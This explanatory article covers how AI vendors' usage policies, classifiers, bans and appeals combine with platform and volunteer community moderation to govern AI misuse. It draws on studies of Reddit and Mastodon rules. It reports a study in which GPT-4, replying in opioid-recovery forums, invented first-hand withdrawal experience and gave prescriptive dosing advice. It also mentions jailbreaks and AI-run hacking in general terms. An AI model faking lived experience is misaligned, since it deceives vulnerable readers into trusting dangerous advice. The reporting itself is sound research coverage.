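# How community moderation and AI vendors' usage policies jointly govern AI misuse

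## Who sets the rules on AI misuse

AI misuse is the use of an AI model to harm people, or to break the rules of the model or of the places where its output appears. Common forms include fraud, harassment, malicious code and fake sexual images of real people. Several bodies restrict these uses at once. The vendor, the company that develops a model and supplies it to users, publishes a usage policy, which is a binding list of prohibited uses. A platform such as Reddit or Discord sets rules for everyone on the site, while volunteer members called moderators write and enforce the rules of individual communities within it. Governments, payment firms, internet hosting firms and the sites that distribute AI models can also intervene. In this arrangement, called layered governance, each body acts at a different point, with its own rules and sanctions.

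AI-generated content is text, images, audio, video or code produced wholly or largely by an AI model. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found explicit definitions on only nine of 40 popular social media platforms, and those definitions differ. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A real photograph with one false detail added by AI could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

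A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. An open-weight model is one that people can download and run themselves, so the vendor neither sees nor controls how they use it.

### What each body can see and do

| Body | What it can see | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Requests, uploads and outputs on its own service | Refuse a request; suspend or close an account | Copies that users have saved; models on other people's machines |
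| Model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Model files, their descriptions, the accounts that upload them | Remove a model; ban an uploader | Files that users have already downloaded |
| Platform | Posts, accounts and reports across the site | Label or remove posts; suspend accounts; ban communities | The making of the content; copies on other sites |
| Volunteer moderators | Posts and reports in their own community | Remove posts; ban members from the community | The same user elsewhere on the platform |
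| Payment and hosting firms | A whole site, as their customer | Withdraw the service | Sites that find another supplier |
| Police, courts and regulators | What victims, companies and investigators bring to them | Fine, imprison, order removal | Conduct that no law covers; people they cannot identify |

The vendor is closest to the point where content is made. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company monitors use, that users who break the rules may lose access, and that users can appeal. A business needs OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, which extends the vendor's control beyond its own products. Vendors can also mark what their models produce. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026), OpenAI said in March 2026 that every video from its generator Sora carried visible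 and invisible signs of origin, and that internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora. Other companies can use such marks. Nine of the platforms that Gao and colleagues examined check uploaded files for digital signatures.

A model host distributes models but never sees what users generate with them. It can take down a model whose description advertises an abusive purpose, but it has little basis for removing a general image model. Removing a model also doesn't delete the copies users have already downloaded.

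Platforms encounter AI output when someone posts it. Gao and colleagues examined pages collected between April and June 2025 and found that 27 of the 40 platforms stated how they govern AI-generated content. Twenty-five applied their existing rules to it, 18 had provisions for disclosing or labelling it, and five added restrictions specific to AI. Only four (Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok) had a dedicated policy page. The study covers published policies, which may differ from what platforms enforce, and smaller sites may behave differently.

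A platform also has power over its advertisers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies behind such advertisements. It cannot delete the apps themselves because they run outside its platforms.

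Payment and hosting firms have cruder control over misuse because they deal with a site as a whole. Gao and colleagues recount that payment firms put pressure on Civitai, and that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, shut down in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider.

The law can punish people whom no company can, but only within narrow bounds. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, subject to conditions such as harm or the intent to cause it. The Act also covers "digital forgeries", including AI-made ones, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. These provisions also cover threats to publish such an image, but not making one and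 keeping it.

Since May 19, 2026, the same Act has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Email is exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports one conviction and two further arrests under the Act's criminal provisions, a small number from which to judge deterrence.

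Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself. By the end of July 2026, xAI, the vendor of the chatbot Grok, had sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned the apps but thought xAI had the better legal argument, because the law as drafted covers far too much.

### Administrators, volunteers and separate servers

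Reddit divides power between employees, whom it calls admins, and volunteer moderators. In a 2024 report filed under a California law, Reddit explained that admins enforce a sitewide policy, while moderators create and enforce the rules of their own communities, known as subreddits. Moderators do most community moderation without the company's involvement. For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities. Some subreddits now have rules on AI-generated content.

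Reddit's user agreement lets the company overturn any volunteer moderator's decision and remove a moderator "for any reason or no reason". Community rules may not conflict with the company's own, and moderators may not present themselves as acting for Reddit. Admins can impose heavier sanctions than moderators can. For many offences, they first issue a warning, then suspend the user for three days, then seven, and finally ban the user from the site permanently. They can also restrict or ban an entire community that keeps breaking sitewide rules.

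Reddit also shapes moderation through the tools it supplies. Android Authority (2026) described Rules Hub, an optional Reddit system that uses a language model to check whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the system flags or removes the post. More than 700 communities had tested it before a wider release.

Mastodon has no central company with comparable authority over every community. It is social media software that people install on their own servers, which exchange posts through an arrangement called federation. According to Mastodon's documentation, moderation is always local, so a moderator on one server can affect only that server's copy of a remote user's account and posts.

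Against a whole server, an administrator has three measures:

- **Reject media** stops the local server from processing any files from the other one, including pictures.
- **Limit** hides the other server's accounts from local users who do not already follow them, and turns new follows into requests.
- **Suspend** shuts out the other server's content and cuts all follow relationships, which do not return if the administrator later relents.

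Administrators can also share blocklists, which other servers can choose to import. By default, users on a suspended server can still read posts from the server that suspended it, so the separation is incomplete. The organisation behind the software has the same powers over its own servers as any other administrator. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* lists a pattern of harmful behaviour as a ground for cutting ties.

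*Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) studied 28,910 rules from 6,660 independently run Mastodon servers and found that harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominated the rules of small and large servers alike. The study included only servers with at least one published rule, so this agreement may not extend to servers without rules, which would be more likely to host material banned elsewhere.

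### A false picture of a neighbour

Suppose a resident, angry about a parking dispute, uploads a photo of a neighbour to an image tool that OpenAI hosts. The resident asks for a realistic picture of the neighbour stealing a parcel from a porch, then posts it to the town's subreddit as a warning to others.

The vendor's rules apply when the resident makes the picture, before anyone posts it. OpenAI forbids harassment, defamation, and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter and bar users from reproducing any person's likeness with the image tools without express consent and all necessary rights. If the resident needed a jailbreak to get the picture, that would also breach OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards.

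Only OpenAI can notice the misuse at this stage, and it can refuse the request or close the account. But it does not know the neighbour, and a user could send the same photograph and much the same words for a joke that the person shown, a friend, had agreed to. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI asked Sora users to attest that they had consent from the people shown, but a resident prepared to frame a neighbour will presumably attest to this falsely.

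Once the picture is on the subreddit, OpenAI can still punish the account that generated it but has no power over the post. The volunteer moderators can delete the post and ban the resident from the subreddit. They apply the rules they have written, which may ban accusations against named people, AI images, or neither. They cannot see the request that produced the picture, but they may have information OpenAI lacked, such as a member's comment that the porch came down last year.

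Reddit's admins can go further and suspend the resident's account across the site. Reddit's *Content Policy* forbids harassment and misleading impersonation, though a picture of somebody else committing a theft fits the harassment rule better. The admins would most likely learn of the post from the neighbour or a moderator. A mark of origin in the file might not help them, because Reddit is not among the nine platforms that Gao and colleagues list as reading such marks.

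By then another user may have copied the picture to a Mastodon server, where Reddit's decision doesn't apply. That server's moderators must judge the picture under their own rules. If they leave it up, other servers can only block the post, the account or the whole server for their own users.

Payment and hosting firms have no reason to act over one post on a very large site. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not help either, because the picture is not intimate. The neighbour would have to rely on general law such as defamation, which usually means paying a lawyer. If the resident had made a realistic fake nude instead, publishing it could be a crime, and Reddit would have to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the neighbour.

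### The same picture from the resident's own computer

If the resident instead makes the picture with an open-weight model on a home computer, the vendor receives no request to refuse and has no account to close. The model's licence may well forbid the use, but the vendor has no way to detect the breach. The model host could have intervened only by removing the model before the resident downloaded it. Whether the file carries a mark of origin then depends on the software the resident chose.

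The subreddit's moderators, Reddit's admins, the Mastodon servers and the courts all keep the powers they had before. But they act later, because no outsider can notice anything until someone reads the post, and by then the neighbour's reputation may already have suffered. They also have less evidence. A court trying to establish who made the picture, for example, can no longer ask the vendor for its records.

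People who study or run these systems disagree about where the main effort should go. Some think vendors should lead, because only they can stop a harmful image before it is made, and they can do so for every user of a hosted model at once. Others think communities should lead, because their members know the people and the context, and their rules apply whatever software made the image. Sceptics of both approaches think enforcement mainly moves the problem elsewhere, usually called displacement, as banned users switch to models that no vendor controls and banned groups move to sites with fewer rules.

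## The case for control by AI vendors

People who want vendors to take the lead first point to timing. In the example of the false picture, the moderators, Reddit and the courts couldn't act until someone posted it. If OpenAI had refused the request, they would have had nothing to deal with.

Vendors also know more about the person asking, because they can see what came before a request and what else the account has been doing. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from a network of fake dating apps to surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. In one case, investigators identified more than 20 organisations that a suspected Russian espionage group was targeting. No platform or moderator would have had that information, because the group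 had no reason to post its plans anywhere.

A vendor's decisions also apply more widely than a moderator's. When a vendor retrains or adds a filter to a hosted model, the change affects everyone who uses the model, including people who use it through another company's product. Anthropic reported that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

Vendors that act at the source do not always act early. Some of the groups in Anthropic's report had done serious damage before the company stopped them, and one had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Attackers also spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim to go after others. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the customer who owns it, so the vendor can't tell from the account alone who is sending them.

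### The written policy

Enforcement begins with the usage policy. OpenAI's current one took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on November 12. Both companies ban weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, harassment, intimate images made without consent and the sexual exploitation of children. Both require human review when a model's output could decide something as serious as a person's job, housing or credit. Anthropic also requires its customers to tell the person that AI was involved.

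Anthropic and OpenAI differ on more contested uses. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything that sexualises minors, but has no general ban on explicit material for adults. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic forbids deceiving voters, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, pointed out that its new policy text omits the earlier ban on targeting voters by their personal profiles.

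Such differences were wider a few years ago. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute had only six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child sexual abuse material and other harm to children in 21, and weapons in seven. Klyman thought these counts might mean that some developers cared more about political and reputational risk than about the amount of harm. However, all 30 policies banned illegal content in general, so even policies that didn't mention child abuse did not permit it.

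Klyman's main complaint was that developers wrote the rules without input from users or outside partners, and that individual users could not negotiate them. Government regulation was uneven. The European Union's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them, while Chinese guidance listed 31 risks that developers had to guard against.

Anthropic published its new policy on October 8, five weeks before it took effect, and OpenAI gave about a month's notice of its own. The objection still holds, because notice lets customers prepare but gives them no say in the policy. How much this matters depends on the rule. Hardly anyone outside the companies would argue for a right to use a chatbot for extortion, so it makes little difference who wrote that ban. It matters more for political campaigning and sexual fiction, because reasonable people disagree about them and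 a handful of companies now set the rules for a very large number of users.

### Training, filtering and review

Usage policies bind users, so vendors also train their models to refuse requests that break them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says, for example, that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could help someone commit an attack. The company still wants ChatGPT to answer a historian or a worried parent who asks about violence, leaving out operational detail if necessary. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it can recognise disguised harmful requests.

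Training does not always work. Klyman cited several studies in which researchers bypassed it, and concluded that even vendors that keep their models on their own servers probably could not enforce their policies in many cases. Vendors have therefore added checks that run alongside the model.

Many of these checks are classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as permitted and prohibited. Anthropic explained in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that its classifiers are versions of Claude, each looking for one kind of violation during the conversation. Several can run at once. The company also computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image users upload to its own products and compares it with databases of known child abuse images.

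Hash matching is good at finding images that investigators have already seen. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the U.S. clearing house for child sexual abuse material (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not yet in databases of known material accounted for 2,018.

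Most misuse is harder to recognise than a known image, because whether a text is harmful can depend on where it is published. Anthropic's new policy forbids customers from planting material that misleads search engines and AI systems, for instance through a network of sites posing as independent sources. Suppose a customer asks for ten articles praising the same kettle. The request looks the same whether the customer plans to publish them openly on the manufacturer's site or on ten sites that pretend to be unconnected. Only someone outside Anthropic who later comes across the sites can tell.

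This blind spot is smaller when the model also does the publishing. A vendor has no record of what a user does with a paragraph or picture copied out of a chat window, but vendors now also sell agents that operate browsers and other software on the user's behalf. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September, AI carried out or coordinated the work, so the company had a record of the actions as well as the words.

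At OpenAI, trained staff examine the accounts and conversations that automated systems flag. They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since a message that seems harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer investigation. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. But a vendor has to collect this information to enforce its policies effectively, so strangers may still read conversations that the user thought were private. Klyman warned that close monitoring could lead to privacy breaches where data protection is weak.

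### Sanctions and appeals

The mildest sanction is a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users when it believes their prompts break the policy. For businesses that build Claude into their own products, it bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business can get a warning because of what its customers typed.

Anthropic can also slow down, limit, suspend or close an account. Rijo compared the old and new texts and found that the company used to reserve these measures for cases where it "learned" of a violation, but now need only "suspect" one. The lower threshold makes sense against an attacker who can do a lot of damage in a day, but it also makes mistakes more likely. Under the new policy, a blocked answer alone does not count as a violation, which should protect people who trigger a filter by accident.

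When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Anthropic likewise forbids banned users from returning through a new or borrowed account.

A ban does not stop a person who is planning an attack from going ahead without the chatbot. OpenAI therefore notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. It first investigates a smaller group of cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult ones. The criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, the means and the time in one conversation. This also means that users cannot know in advance exactly what would lead to a report. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as well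 as cases where a child may be in imminent danger.

Both companies let users appeal bans, and each decides the appeals against its own bans. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, and can export data or delete the account from the same screen. Users can also request a review if their employer's account is on hold. Anthropic has warned on its help page of slower replies than normal, a serious problem for someone whose work depends on the account.

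### Permission to test the safeguards

Attackers and researchers looking for weaknesses may use identical prompts to bypass a safeguard. OpenAI responds by banning both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". It may grant a partner an exception after reviewing the partner, its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only that partner and use. The policy's only worked example concerns national security and law enforcement, not academic research.

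Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to bypass its restrictions intentionally, for example by jailbreaking, without the company's prior authorisation. In two fields where legitimate work resembles misuse, users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, security specialists through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The policy also allows people to test the security of computer systems they own or have permission to test.

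These programmes answer one of Klyman's objections, that strict rules block beneficial work. A hospital security team whose work is repeatedly blocked by Claude's filters can now apply to one. The programmes do less for researchers who study the safeguards themselves. Anyone who wants to test how easily jailbreaks work on Claude must first get permission from Anthropic, which can refuse.

Klyman reported that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers in 2024, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy contains such an exemption today. The vendors have a fair reason not to offer one, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and an exemption based on that claim would be worthless. But if researchers may test a model only with permission, the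 public learns about its weaknesses mainly from people the vendor has approved.

Other useful work has no programme of its own. Klyman gave the example of social services that try to reduce the harm drugs do to people who use them. A blanket ban on content about illegal drugs can hinder these services as much as it hinders dealers.

### What the ban figures count

In 2024, outsiders knew little about whether vendors enforced their usage policies. Klyman cited a review of 14 developers, of which ten disclosed some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons for enforcement decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

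Anthropic has since published figures every six months. The table lists the counts from February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the two sets from 2026, the first published in January (Anthropic, 2026). The last column is the number of reversals divided by the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
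| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but Anthropic's figures do not show why. The company may have gained many more users, become better at detecting violations, faced a wave of automatically created accounts, or applied its rules more strictly, and several of these may have happened at once.

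The figures also do not separate one kind of violation from another. Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, for breaking its terms of service, and for signing up from countries it does not serve. A student who opened an account from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as a fraudster who wrote scam messages. Anthropic's two 2025 publications mentioned only its usage policy as a ground for bans. It has listed the other grounds since January 2026, so the earlier and later counts may not cover the same violations.

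Even a complete breakdown of bans by reason would not show how much misuse they prevented. One person can hold dozens of accounts, and a banned user can open another or switch to a different model. Some bans come after the harm is done. The most successful interventions may not appear in the count at all. If Claude refuses to write a threatening letter and the user gives up, the harm is avoided without a ban. Better refusals could even reduce the number of bans. To estimate prevention, researchers would need to know how much misuse there was to begin with and what banned users did next.

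The figures on appeals have caused more anger. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported an outcry among developers who had lost their accounts (*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, 2026). It calculated that Anthropic was banning more than 60,000 accounts a day, and took the failure of nine in ten appeals as a sign that the appeals process was nearly useless. It also assumed that most people who appealed were serious professional users, based only on the effort an appeal takes.

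A low success rate could equally mean that most of the bans were right. By its own later judgement, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in six months. The true number is probably higher, because only about one ban in 29 was appealed and some people with a good case will not have bothered. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. It is probably far lower than that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. An independent check on a random sample of bans would narrow this range considerably.

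Enforcement also costs the vendor money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported an estimate from the company's filing for a stock market listing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In 2024 Klyman suspected that some firms published policies as public relations, which costs nothing if the policies aren't enforced. Anthropic is doing more than that when it closes millions of accounts and warns investors about lost sales. But it also has a financial reason to go easy on large customers, and the total number of closed accounts can't show whether it does, because it counts every account equally.

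### Models that vendors cannot switch off

All of these steps depend on the vendor running the model. They stop working once a developer releases the model's weights, and users can then also remove its built-in safeguards. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study had released their main models with open weights. Their policies contained an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for the closed developers. Klyman suggested as one reason that a developer has less to lose from a ban it cannot enforce.

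The licences that forbid misuse of such models also have a legal weakness, because they rely on copyright and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's files. Companies will probably obey the licences anyway to avoid legal trouble, and most private users never wanted to do anything prohibited, so the weakness matters mainly for the people the policy was written to stop.

How much open-weight models weaken the case for vendor control depends partly on how capable they are. As long as they trail the best closed models, vendors' safeguards delay the point at which anyone can download a model with the most dangerous new abilities. The delay helps if others use it, for example to fix software flaws that a new model can find. The gap doesn't matter for misuse that requires little capability, such as making a convincing fake photograph or writing an abusive message, because older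 open-weight models can already do these things.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that attackers do not always need the best model. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in its September report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model classes. The company cites the strong safeguards on those models. Another possibility is that cheaper models were good enough, in which case open-weight models of similar ability would soon work just as well.

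Vendors are trying to keep the gap from closing by restricting distillation, in which developers improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI argues that distillation can pass on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Since November 20, OpenAI's policy has detailed the kinds of help with training rival models that it forbids, including labels, scores and corrections as well as answers. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification of existing restrictions. Anthropic also bans distillation without its permission.

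The safety argument has merit, but the same rule also protects both companies from competitors. Klyman had already found in 2024 that 16 of the 30 developers banned using their models to build a competing service. The rule also has the same weakness as every other rule in a usage policy, because a vendor can close the accounts of a firm that copies its model but cannot take back the answers the firm has already collected.

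## The case for rules made by communities

A vendor writes one usage policy for all its users, so the policy can forbid only what is harmful almost everywhere. Communities often object to uses of AI that would be acceptable elsewhere. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of Reddit communities' rules about AI. One subreddit accepts AI-written salsa recipes if the poster has made the salsa and includes a real photograph of it. Another bans AI-generated content because its moderators regard hip-hop as a human art. OpenAI cannot check whether a poster made the salsa, and neither rule would suit a usage policy that covers all its users.

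The main argument for community rules is that what counts as misuse depends on what a community is for. Godot, an open-source program for building video games, relies on volunteers to review the code that newcomers submit. In *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a forum discussion of the project's stricter rules on AI contributions, one participant argued that the rules had more to do with training newcomers than with poor code. When experienced volunteers correct a newcomer's code, the newcomer learns and may one day help run the project, whereas correcting a language model's code trains nobody. The participant added that the Zig programming language project had banned AI-written submissions for similar reasons. On this view, even flawless code can break a community's norms, but the AI vendor sees only a lawful request for a working program.

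Members also bear much of the burden when someone misuses AI in their community. They read the posts, review the code and settle disputes, so they notice problems early and have a reason to deal with them. Lloyd and colleagues think many AI rules began as responses to such problems, since moderators in 15 earlier interviews often described a problem with AI that came before the rule.

Supporters of community rules also argue that people are more likely to follow rules they helped make. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups could manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, without central control. Her principles for doing so included setting clear boundaries, letting members help make the rules, and nesting small bodies within larger ones. As Muralidharan and colleagues recount, researchers later applied these ideas to online forums, and studies of Wikipedia found that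 volunteers with enough autonomy could create and enforce complex systems of rules.

There is less direct evidence that taking part in writing rules makes people comply with them. Muralidharan and colleagues cite research in which teaching Reddit users about the rules increased compliance, but the teaching might work just as well if someone else had written the rules.

### Advice in opioid-recovery forums

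Context matters most where a plausible answer can hurt someone. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits where people recovering from opioid addiction support each other. From the subreddits' 42 written rules, they first drew six expectations that members have of a reply, including respect for anonymity and no prescriptive guidance on matters such as doses.

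Other expectations were unwritten. The researchers identified them by comparing comments members had upvoted with those they had downvoted, and by reviewing 61 earlier articles on online health communities. For example, members valued replies that drew on the writer's own experience and did not want anyone to overwhelm a distressed person with information.

Mittal and colleagues then had a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 reply to posts written before ChatGPT existed. A second model judged whether each reply met each expectation, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. GPT-4 respected anonymity in 94% of replies and avoided marketing in 99%. But 35% of replies gave prescriptive guidance, such as a dose or a schedule for coming off a medication. About 40% offered the wrong kind of support, such as facts to someone who needed comfort. Only 5% met the expectation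 that factual advice should come with a credible source.

Some of the worst replies counted as meeting a norm. In about 30% of them, GPT-4 invented the first-hand experience that members value. One reply told a person frustrated with Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction, that the writer had been through quitting it too. That sentence would be unremarkable in a short story, but in a recovery forum it could lead a reader to trust dangerous advice, because members give weight to people who have been through withdrawal themselves.

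Nobody posted these replies, and the researchers tested only one model, which is more than three years old, so the percentages may be very different for the replies that members of such forums read today. Newer models may invent a past less often, but they also have no experience of withdrawal.

Mittal and colleagues suggest labels that discourage AI replies to particular posts, such as those that ask for lived experience or medical expertise, or that describe a high-risk situation. They consider outright bans and compulsory disclosure rigid and impractical. A community can distinguish between posts in this way, but a vendor usually can't, because it does not know where the user will post the answer.

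### How many Reddit communities have AI rules

Lloyd and colleagues counted the Reddit communities that had written rules on AI. They compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared on Reddit's public list of communities in both July 2023 and November 2024.

A search for AI-related words gave only a rough count of the subreddits that govern AI use, because a rule can mention AI without governing its use. One subreddit, for example, allows posts about AI only at weekends. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, then had a small OpenAI model label the same subreddits. When the model made a mistake, such as treating a ban on bots as a ban on AI, they added the example to its instructions and tried again on a new sample. After three rounds, the model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers used it on the full set.

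| Subreddits present in both crawls | With AI rules, July 2023 | With AI rules, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of communities with AI rules doubled in 16 months, both overall and among the largest subreddits. Only 1.2% of subreddits had one, partly because more than two-thirds had no published rules at all. Of those with rules in November 2024, about 4% had one on AI. AI rules cover a larger share of users than of subreddits, because large communities are much more likely to have them. In the wider 2024 data, the median subreddit with an AI rule had 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for subreddits with only other rules and 90 for those with none.

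These figures are two years old, and the present share is probably higher. Among subreddits founded between the two crawls, 1.5% already had an AI rule by November 2024. Lloyd and colleagues also thought the rules might disappear if AI use became unremarkable or if bans reduced participation.

Art and celebrity subreddits were over-represented among communities with AI rules. Celebrity subreddits made up 18% of these communities but 4% of those whose rules did not mention AI. For art subreddits, the shares were 13% and 2%. Humour and personal support communities were under-represented, with support groups making up 2.5% of the communities with AI rules and 9% of the others.

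Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of support groups may already agree about AI, so nobody needs to write the rule down. More worryingly, the opioid study suggests that an invented story of recovery may cause no dispute if it looks like the replies that members reward, so moderators may never learn that they need a rule.

### What the rules are for

When AI rules on Reddit give a reason, it is most often the quality or authenticity of posts. Of the 4,458 rules that Lloyd and colleagues classified, 13% objected to AI content as low quality, 12% as inauthentic, 11% as low effort and 7% as unoriginal. Ethical objections appeared in 3% of the rules and concerns about inaccuracy in less than 1%. A rule could give several reasons, but at least two in five gave none on the researchers' list.

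Few of the rules dealt with the harms that vendors put at the top of their policies. About 5% mentioned deepfakes and 1% concerned harassment. In celebrity subreddits, 77% of the AI rules covered "fakes", but the word seemed to refer mainly to heavily edited photographs, which moderators often listed with low-resolution pictures and white borders. These rules protect the quality of a picture collection, and any protection for the person in the picture is incidental.

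Moderators can still use their older rules against serious misuse. Leibmann and colleagues found rules on respect for others, which include bans on harassment and hate speech, in 72% of the communities they studied. A moderator could use such a rule to remove the false picture of the neighbour without mentioning AI. Counting only AI rules therefore understates what communities can do about abuse.

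Lloyd and colleagues also think their count under-represents adult communities, where abuse may be more common, because it included only subreddits on Reddit's public list. They read only the official rules field of each subreddit, so they missed anything that moderators had put in a wiki or a pinned discussion.

### Full bans, partial bans and disclosure

Lloyd and colleagues sorted the rules by how much AI use they allow. The shares add up to more than 100% because one rule can fall into several categories, such as by banning AI text while allowing labelled AI images.

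| Kind of rule | Share of AI rules | Example from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 55% | Moderators remove all posts with AI-generated content, citing the animator Hayao Miyazaki's opposition to AI |
| Partial ban | 24% | No AI-generated fan art unless a human has substantially edited it |
| Required disclosure | 18% | The title must state that AI made the art, and the poster must name the service |
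| Explicit permission under conditions | 19% | AI may write the recipe, but the poster must make the salsa |
| AI required | 1% | Members may post only images that AI generated |

A full ban is the easiest rule to write and understand, which may be why it is the most common. It also excludes uses that few members would mind, such as correcting grammar. A partial ban can allow those uses, but then someone has to decide how much editing is substantial. Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, but the posters who most want to deceive them have the least reason to comply.

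Members may prefer other kinds of rules to bans. Leibmann and colleagues studied how members discussed the running of their communities and found more favourable views where rules told people what they could do instead of what they could not. In Lloyd and colleagues' data, 97% of AI rules contained a prohibition, while 68% contained some positive instruction or permission.

Leibmann and colleagues also found that members' views of their community's governance improved as soon as moderators added a rule, but that the improvement usually faded after about six months. Their data cover rules of all kinds up to December 2023, so a new AI ban might have a different effect. Approval among people who still discuss a community may also hide the views of those who left because of the rule.

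### Larger communities, longer rules

Small groups can often manage without written rules because members know each other and pick up the norms. Data on Mastodon servers from August 2024 fit this account. Muralidharan and colleagues found that servers with ten times as many users had on average 34% more rules, and their rules contained 53% more words and covered 23% more topics. Servers with ten times as many connections to other servers had only 9% more rules on average.

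Longer rules were also harder to read. For each tenfold increase in a community's users, the rules scored about eight points lower on a 100-point scale of reading ease. This weakens the argument that communities write rules their members understand. Large communities attract the most newcomers, who need the rules more than regular members do, and those with limited English will struggle most with dense text.

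The comparison doesn't prove that growth causes rules to multiply, because it covers different servers at one moment, and size explained only a small part of the variation between them. Muralidharan and colleagues could recover the older rules of 60 servers, and only 11 of these had noticeably changed their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were leaving Twitter for Mastodon. Communities may differ in how many rules they start with and in whether they add more as they grow. The study also did not examine rules on AI, though the pattern resembles the one on Reddit, where AI rules are far more common in large communities.

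### The r/opensource ban

A dispute on Reddit in October 2026 showed how much a local rule can harm a community's own members. The subreddit r/opensource is a general forum for open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share. Developers go there to find users and collaborators. On October 24, a moderator, Wolvereness, announced that the forum would no longer accept any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI".

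The announcement also set conditions for projects with no AI in them. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a project had to be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting it needed a Reddit account at least a year old with a significant record of activity. Registered nonprofits could ask in advance for an exemption from these minimums. Anyone else who tried to post and then asked for an exception would receive a permanent ban.

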